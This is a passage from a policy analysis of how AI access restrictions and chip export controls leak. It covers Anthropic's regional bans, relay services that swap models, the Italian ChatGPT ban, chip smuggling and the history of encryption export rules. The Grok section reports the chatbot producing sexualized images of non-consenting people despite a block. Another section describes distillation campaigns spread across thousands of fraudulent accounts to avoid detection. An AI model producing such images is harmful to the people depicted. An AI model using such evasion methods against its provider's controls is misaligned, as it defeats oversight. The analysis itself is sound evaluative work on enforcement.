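On the other hand, it leaves out everybody Anthropic missed. If a Shanghai company uses Claude through an undetected Singapore subsidiary, its payments look like ordinary revenue. The range is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for revenue from excluded regions. Suppose the share was 6%, and a third of it, or 2% of all revenue, came from regional breaches. If Anthropic had caught half of the regional breaches by value, the true figure would be 4% of revenue, and if it had caught only a fifth, 10%.

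Revenue may also understate how much these customers used Claude, because relays that run on free credits or shared subscriptions pay Anthropic little or nothing for their use. Even an exact figure would be a share of Anthropic's sales, so it would not show how much of the demand from excluded regions gets past the restrictions.

Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026 and expects the share of revenue from rule-breaking customers to shrink. A smaller share wouldn't necessarily mean that enforcement was working, because customers might be hiding better and the rest of the business is growing quickly. Total revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If rule-breaking customers had paid the same amount in both quarters, a 6% share would have fallen to about 4% even if Anthropic had closed no accounts. The company also warned that banned users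 can return through new accounts, and that better monitoring may raise the estimate by uncovering breaches it had missed.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures for complying with export rules had not always been effective and that third parties had got round its controls. Anthropic didn't quantify this.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, about ten times the number that Anthropic (2025) reported for the second half of 2024.

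| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed (3.6%, then 3.5%), so the increase in reversals came from more bans and a higher success rate for appeals. Anthropic may have used broader criteria for bans and caught more innocent people, it may have started to review appeals more generously, or banned users may have become better at writing them.

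The reports don't show how many of the bans were regional. In publishing its count for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and its regional policy. Part of the increase comes from this change if the earlier counts left out regional bans, but the counts are comparable if Anthropic only clarified the wording. The company has also grown, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 about 12 times what it was a year earlier, so it probably has many more accounts to ban.

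Even a count of regional bans alone would show only how many accounts Anthropic closed, not how many people used them or how much. Anthropic may have closed an account after a minute or after a year.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT use that OpenAI may never have detected. Early versions of ChatGPT had a recognizable style that favored words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before it existed, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. They ran the program on preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and compared countries where OpenAI allowed ChatGPT with countries where it didn't. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China.

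By August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China showed traces of ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Domestic chatbots probably explain little of the difference, because Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese rival, didn't open to the general public until the end of that month. The detection program also flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, but these false alarms were about as common in countries without access as in those with it.

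Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective among scientists. Their data can't give a leakage rate directly, because dividing 22 by 11 gives 200%, and use can't exceed what it would have been without the restriction unless the restriction itself increased demand. Chinese scientists must therefore have had more use for ChatGPT than the average scientist elsewhere, probably because many of them write in a foreign language. To allow for this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the countries without access.

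Probably well over half of the Chinese scientists who wanted ChatGPT's help with an abstract got it despite the block. If the block had cut Chinese use in half, about 45% of Chinese preprints would have shown traces of ChatGPT without the block, four times the rate in countries with access. That is possible, but the Asian comparison provides no evidence of such high demand.

The study's evidence from the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release is much weaker. Bao and colleagues treat this period as the cleanest test because ChatGPT had no major public competitor, and they found no significant difference between countries with and without access. But hardly anyone had used it for a paper yet. In biology and medicine, the program flagged about 2.6% of ordinary preprints, barely above its false-alarm rate. In the other fields, the estimate for countries without access was 2.1 points lower, with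 a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so even a block that worked well could have produced this result.

Polishing an abstract also takes very little access. One laboratory member with a working account can do it for everyone, and a paid editor abroad could do it for authors who have no account. Leakage measured in papers could therefore be much higher than leakage measured in requests. The benefit may also have been small. Biology preprints with traces of ChatGPT got slightly more views and downloads than others by the same senior scientists, but not measurably more citations. If people use the product mostly to improve their English, their use does little to undermine a restriction meant to deny a strategically important capability.

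The checks have also changed since then. In 2023 a new user needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, and in July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of users in unsupported places. The result is good evidence of how well fairly light checks stop educated, motivated people, but weaker evidence of how well Claude's identity checks work in 2026.

### Relay services in AI research

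AI researchers often publish their code, which sometimes contains the web address of a relay. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used these addresses to study "shadow APIs", their term for relay services that don't disclose where they get their access.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 that came with code. The code called a commercial language model in 92 of these papers, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one relay. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same relay addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated this until they found no more. By December 2025 they had identified 17 relays and 187 papers that used them, including 116 that had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China.

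The 23% is more useful than the 187 because it has a denominator, but with only 92 projects, the true share for similar papers could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 32%. The projects came from researchers all over the world, including places where the official API is available and a relay is just cheaper, so the 23% isn't a leakage rate. It also misses Chinese researchers who used the official API through a VPN, because their code looks the same as anybody else's, and those who removed the relay's address before publishing.

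Relays are unreliable for scientific work. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their study. Once a relay shuts down, other researchers can't repeat an experiment through it or find out which model produced the original answers.

### What relay customers receive

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the relays, chosen for their popularity and wide range of models. They bought access to eight models from each, which made 24 combinations, and checked whether each relay supplied the model it advertised. They used fingerprinting, which involves sending carefully chosen questions to an unknown model and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but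 differed from it by a suspicious amount.

Two of the eight models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so no American restriction kept Chinese customers from using them. The fingerprints gave these matches for the six American models.

| Model advertised | Relay A | Relay E | Relay H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 | GLM-4 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
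| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Seven of these 18 combinations (39%) failed. But in four of the seven, the customer seemed to receive a larger or newer model than the one they had paid for. A relay has little reason to give away a more expensive model, so these four may be test errors or cases where the relay had stopped offering the older model. In the other three, customers clearly got less than they paid for, because a small Chinese open-weight model, GLM-4 or Qwen2.5-7B, appeared in place of an OpenAI model.

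When Zhang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of set-ups that used the claimed model and missed 5% of substitutions. It is therefore unlikely that all 11 failures were false alarms. However, they tested only three pairs of models, and the method might be worse at distinguishing closely related models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

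A customer could easily miss the substitution of one model for another. Qwen2.5-7B answered 43% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini answered 45%. The gap was larger in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

The largest drop in quality was on questions from American medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official API but only about 37% through each of the three relays. The fingerprints identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time, so model substitution does not appear to explain the drop. Accuracy on legal questions also fell, by 40 to 43 percentage points.

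Zhang and colleagues don't know why. The relays might have limited how long the model could think, cut its answers short or altered the questions. All three agreed with the official API on almost the same share of the medical questions (between 49.57% and 49.65%), which suggests a common cause. They might buy from the same supplier or use the same settings, since 11 of the 17 relays run on closely related open-source software. The other models lost much less accuracy on the medical questions, so the 37% is a poor guide to what relay customers usually receive.

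Counting every request sent to a relay would overstate leakage. When a customer in China pays for GPT-5 but receives GLM-4, no restricted use has taken place, because GLM-4 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. When the relay supplies the right model but it performs badly, restricted use has taken place, but the customer misses out on much of the model's capability.

The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole market because the three relays were not a random sample, relays can change suppliers from one day to the next, and none of the 24 combinations involved Claude. The customers who matter most to a security-minded provider are also the least likely to be fooled, because a laboratory that buys a million answers can first test a few hundred against the official API and choose a relay that passes.

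### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is a rare example of a country suddenly losing a chatbot that people already used. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there until 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italian output fell by about 50% relative to the other countries, then recovered. Use of Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from, rose in Italy, as did searches for tools such as VPNs. The economists concluded that users quickly got around the block but lost some working time doing so.

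That may well be right, but the data don't show anyone returning to ChatGPT. Programmers could equally have switched to another tool or gone back to working as they had before ChatGPT's release a few months earlier.

The size of the initial fall is also hard to accept. For average output to drop by half, the programmers who produced at least half of it would have had to be using ChatGPT and stop working altogether when they lost it. ChatGPT was only four months old, and losing it would slow most users down rather than stop them. Chance or other events in Italy that week could also have affected a result measured over only two days.

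A later study by the same economists, covering over 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If some people work better without ChatGPT at first, a recovery in output is poor evidence that they got around the ban.

The Italian block was also unusually mild. OpenAI wanted to return, and users had reason to think the ban would be short. Someone who expects to wait four weeks has less reason to pay for a VPN than someone in Russia who expects to wait years. But OpenAI had no security motive to look for Italians using VPNs, and they faced few of the obstacles that Claude's users in China face now.

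### Grok's image block

A block on one feature can fail even when users don't disguise their location. In January 2026, the month xAI announced its geoblock on sexualized images, nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 at the end. The reporters got these images by asking the chatbot directly, while Grok's public account on X, where the scandal had begun, had become much more restrained.

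Grok complied with 82%, and later 67%, of the requests that reporters wrote to test it. These rates don't measure how far the total number of images fell. That number could have dropped sharply once the public account stopped answering. The rates also don't show how well the geoblock itself worked, because Grok could have complied for other reasons. It may have failed to recognize a request as sexual, xAI may not have extended the block to every version of the product, or xAI may have judged that some of the images were legal where the reporter was. The drop from 82% to 67% could be an improvement, but with so few requests it could also be chance.

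A proper test of the geoblock would require sending identical requests from a place where the images are legal and from a place where they are illegal, both directly and through a VPN in the second case. If Grok refused only the direct requests from the place where the images are illegal, the geoblock would work but a VPN would bypass it. If Grok complied every time, the location check would make no difference. The Reuters results look more like the second outcome, at least for the chatbot, so even perfect location data might not have prevented most of those images.

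A feature-level block is harder to get right than a block on a whole product. Anthropic has to decide only once whether to let a user in when it excludes a country from Claude, while xAI has to judge every request, in every version of its product, to block a type of image in a particular place. A mistake about either the content or the user's location lets the image through.

### Copying a model through false accounts

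In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. Anthropic said that one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The pattern therefore became visible only across thousands of accounts, in repeated requests for the same narrow skills, such as programming and using software tools.

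The 24,000 accounts also show that ban counts can understate how serious a breach is. They equal about 0.2% of the accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, yet few breaches of the regional policy could matter more to the company.

Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic holds the records. The company also had an interest in the result, since it used the episode to argue for strict controls on chip exports. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of similar campaigns on an industrial scale. The memo supports Anthropic's account to the extent that the government relied on its own evidence rather than on reports from American AI companies.

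Even if the attribution is correct, people can reasonably disagree about how much the copying helped. For comparison, in early 2025 DeepSeek openly described training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model, R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. If each exchange with Claude yielded one useful example, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of that number, and MiniMax's 13 million would be about 16 times as many. DeepSeek may have done little more than run an experiment, while MiniMax had enough examples for serious training.

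People who doubt that distillation, even in large volumes, explains much of China's progress can point out that a strong model needs things nobody can copy from a chatbot's answers, such as chips, a capable base model and skilled engineers. Recent models also learn by attempting problems and having their attempts scored, and another model's finished answers only partly substitute for that. On this view, Claude's answers might save a good laboratory a few months on particular skills but wouldn't make a weak laboratory strong.

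The counterargument is that a few months are valuable when models improve as quickly as they do now. A laboratory that trains on a leading model's answers also doesn't have to pay experts to write examples, and it can use Claude to grade its own model's work, so Claude can help with training on scores as well as on examples. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Laboratories that have done this secretly are unlikely to publish it, but American companies could run the experiment with their own models. The result would be better evidence of what the restriction protects than another count of accounts.

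Preventing access at this scale is hard. If Anthropic had closed 90% of these accounts before they sent any requests, and the laboratories had not replaced them, about 1.6 million exchanges would still have got through. That is twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models.

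## AI chips and computing power rented across borders

A laboratory that copies another model's answers still needs chips to train its own model, and Chinese laboratories have mostly used American ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies get around these restrictions by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries.

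### What American companies may sell to China

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricts chips mainly by performance. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before BIS began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The US government relaxed the licence requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

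In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. The following month BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are far over the limit.

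Few H200s seem to have reached China. American reluctance can't be the whole reason, because the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated on 11 November that about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Six days later, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and had stopped shipping them. If those sales were only 40,000 chips, each would have cost $60,000, so Grunewald's estimate may be too low.

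*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the American approval still stands. So at the start of December 2026, an American company could get a licence to sell H200-class chips to China, but the US would normally refuse one for anything more powerful. Nvidia, the largest seller, had stopped using its licences.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers estimate how many chips are smuggled by extrapolating from cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, a working cloud company buys large quantities from Nvidia or a server maker and sends some of them on to China. They ran the model many times with different plausible numbers of companies and order sizes. The median estimate for 2024 was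 about 140,000 smuggled chips, but anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible.

As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, the predecessor of the H200. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, and some may have had none.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

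Epoch, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling.

A simplified version of Epoch's model shows how much the result depends on the assumed detection rate. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest case and half of those in the second-largest reached China, the total falls to about 190,000. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, about 153,000 remain. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is about 610,000, close to the 530,000 from Epoch's fuller model. It would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10%, and only 190,000 with a rate of 80%.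 Epoch considers that whole range of detection rates plausible.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the quantity each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000. The final estimate blends the two results.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
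|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's model of the Chinese market follows the CNAS method. A mistake about how much a typical seller handles would affect all three.

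Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Economists found the same kind of gap between European and Central Asian records of goods bound for Russia. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. This estimate covers only one route and assumes that all the servers missing from Malaysia's records contained AI chips.

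C4ADS (2026), an American research organization, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth $13.4 million. The total is small mostly because the search covered only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the highest estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The largest criminal case involved about 80,000 chips, which would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts suggests roughly a million chips. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate and has published only part of it.

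China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, but legal trade through third countries also produces a gap, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones.

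### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch's figures imply that China had bought legally or produced domestically about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The smuggled share depends on where in Epoch's range the true figure falls.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of computing power located in China |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

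ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Zakaria's figure of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 16% of that total, and Epoch's figure of 660,000 would be 24%. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI.

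Smuggled chips' share of the computing power China acquires for training seems to have risen since 2024. CNAS estimated the share at about 10% for that year, with a range of 1 to 40%. In 2025 smugglers switched to more powerful Blackwell chips, and the American restriction on the H20 sent more buyers to the grey market. Chinese production is unlikely to replace these chips soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

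Leakage through smuggling is probably lower than the smuggled share of 35%, because without the controls China would probably have bought many more American chips than it now has from all sources.

### What the criminal cases show

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that four federal cases since 2025 follow a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork.

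In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people at the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers allegedly went to a front company, reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, and then through brokers to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025 alone. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

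BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. Checking the electricity supply could also have raised suspicion, because the servers needed over 100 megawatts and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

The other cases were much smaller. Hao Global's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. ALX Solutions, a California company, is accused of diverting about 1,600 H100s, and Janford Realtor, a Florida company, about 400 older A100s. The Justice Department says that ALX used freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, and that Janford, which never dealt in real estate despite its name, sent its chips through Malaysia and Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how smugglers' messages have also become evidence.

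The profits from smuggling chips are large compared with the resources for catching smugglers. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. CNAS calculated that three reported deals together probably earned $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

The most disputed case, that of the Singapore company Megaspeed, has not led to charges, and the company denies smuggling. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the US government began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In an audit late that year, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had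 visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips.

The missing Megaspeed chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of cases. If Nvidia's second count is right, the simplified calculation above gives about 430,000 smuggled H100-equivalents instead of 610,000. But two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. Nobody has confirmed this, and some of those chips may already be in Epoch's total.

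The diversion of some chips to China is no longer in dispute. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion, but admitted to Congress in December 2026 that some chips had ended up in China.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can use a chip without owning or importing it. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia legally buys Nvidia servers and rents them to a developer in Shanghai. The developer's engineers upload their data, train a model remotely and download it, while the chips stay in Malaysia. Until November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

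OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of data to Malaysia and trained models there on rented Nvidia servers. The volume of data may explain the trip, because a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about three months to send at one gigabit per second. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* cites people in the industry who said that smuggling had become harder, which was pushing companies towards renting.

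Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba on a much larger scale. Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money and taken its Malaysian business as security, so renting the chips was close to owning them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that BIS began mapping such arrangements after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to avoid the limits on chip shipments. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting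 GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies' operations there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without triggering the licence requirement. Those 7,000 chips would be useful for running a finished model, but much less useful for training a large one than 7,000 chips in one place.

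The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it has the same difficulties as Anthropic's ownership checks. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build one there and use it from China.

Soon afterwards, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Some of this may be temporary caution while companies work out what the rule requires.

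The Remote Access Security Act would put the power to control remote use into law. This matters because the November rule controls remote use indirectly, through chip exports, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's legal claims about earlier rentals contestable. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation.

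### Checking where a chip is

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a technical check on chip smuggling in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The chip replies to a signal, and because the reply can't travel faster than light, the time it takes to arrive limits how far the chip can be from the sender.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the chip.
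2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip can be at most.

If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur proves it is within 1,000 km of the city, it can't be on the Chinese mainland. A VPN doesn't help a smuggler, because only the chip can produce the signature, and a relay adds delay, which makes the chip appear farther away. To defeat the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key or tamper with the chip's software, which is much harder than disguising an internet address.

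Getting no reply from a chip is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no internet connection. Nvidia says it found Megaspeed's missing chips in warehouses, where they could not have replied if they were switched off. A regulator would therefore have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before its owner must allow an inspection.

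The check would have been very useful in the Super Micro case, since fake servers can fool a visitor but can't produce the real servers' signatures. It would reveal nothing about Alibaba's use of chips in Malaysia, because it would correctly show that the chips were there.

CNAS recommended that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips within six months of becoming law and make sellers report suspected diversion.

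In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches or back doors into chips, saying they would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust was real, because China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

A location check can work without a kill switch. In the version CNAS recommended, the owner proves where the chip is, and nobody gains the power to switch it off or read its data. Any added software can contain flaws, so the security objection still applies, but it is much weaker against a signed reply than against remote control. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a foreign customer may distrust a chip that reports to an American company, however little it reveals.

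Nvidia weakened its own case in December 2025, when it announced monitoring software for data centres that can estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so it helps an honest cloud company keep track of its equipment but does little against a smuggler, who can leave it off. If installation were a licence condition, refusing it would be a warning sign. Chips already in China would be unaffected unless their owners chose to update them.

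### How chips differ from accounts

Chips are easier to control than online accounts in several ways. Each one has a serial number and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large shipment needs a supplier, a freight company and a building with enough electricity. An investigator can count the chips in a data centre, as Nvidia did, and compare the total with sales records. A relay operator can replace a banned Claude account within hours, but replacing a seized shipment of 1,000 servers probably takes weeks and a lot of money.

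The advantage reverses after a successful evasion, because Anthropic can close a reseller's account the day it finds it, while a smuggled chip keeps working even if a court convicts everyone who moved it. Moonshot, for example, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites. The servers apparently belong to a drone distributor and previously belonged to a firm controlled by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents, but if they are accurate, no American company can switch those servers off. The servers lose value as better chips appear, so stopping new shipments still widens the gap over time.

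Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips that have been sold. If BIS refuses a licence, a data centre in Malaysia can cut off its Chinese customers in a day, though they keep any models they have already trained. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim used a similar distinction in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* to argue that outright sales reduce America's lead for little benefit.

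The November rule could therefore backfire if Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips turn to smuggled ones, which the United States can't cut off remotely. But smuggling costs more than renting and has become riskier, and some developers may have to manage with less computing power. Grey-market prices in China should give an early sign of any shift to smuggling, because a surge in demand would raise them before it appeared in trade records or court cases.

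## Export controls on the AI models themselves

A government can also restrict a finished AI model, which is much easier to copy than a chip. The United States tried similar export controls on encryption software in the 1990s.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until the end of 1996, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The government feared that exports would stop its intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications.

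In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Friends posted it online, in one case with the label "US only", and people abroad had copies within days. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, but prosecutors never charged him. Later, download sites, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked users to confirm their country and promise not to export the program. These checks had little effect, because one person who passed them, honestly or not, could post a copy for everyone else. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported the code legally by printing it in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

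The rules worked better on ordinary products. Companies such as Netscape exported a weaker version of their web browsers, with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. A French student broke one in about eight days in 1995 using roughly 120 computers, and by 1997 a graduate student in California needed only three and a half hours. The weak version became common even in the United States, because many Americans didn't bother to fill in the forms required for the strong one. Millions of people used weak encryption without thinking about it, although anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it anywhere in the world.

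The US government relaxed the rules in January 2000, but many web servers and browsers continued to support the old export-grade encryption. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam. A browser and a website agree on an encryption method when they connect, and an attacker on the network could interfere so that they settled on a 512-bit export key, which the 1990s rules had allowed. For FREAK, breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public, including the US National Security Agency's. Rules meant to weaken foreigners' security were therefore still putting Americans at risk 15 years after the government relaxed them.

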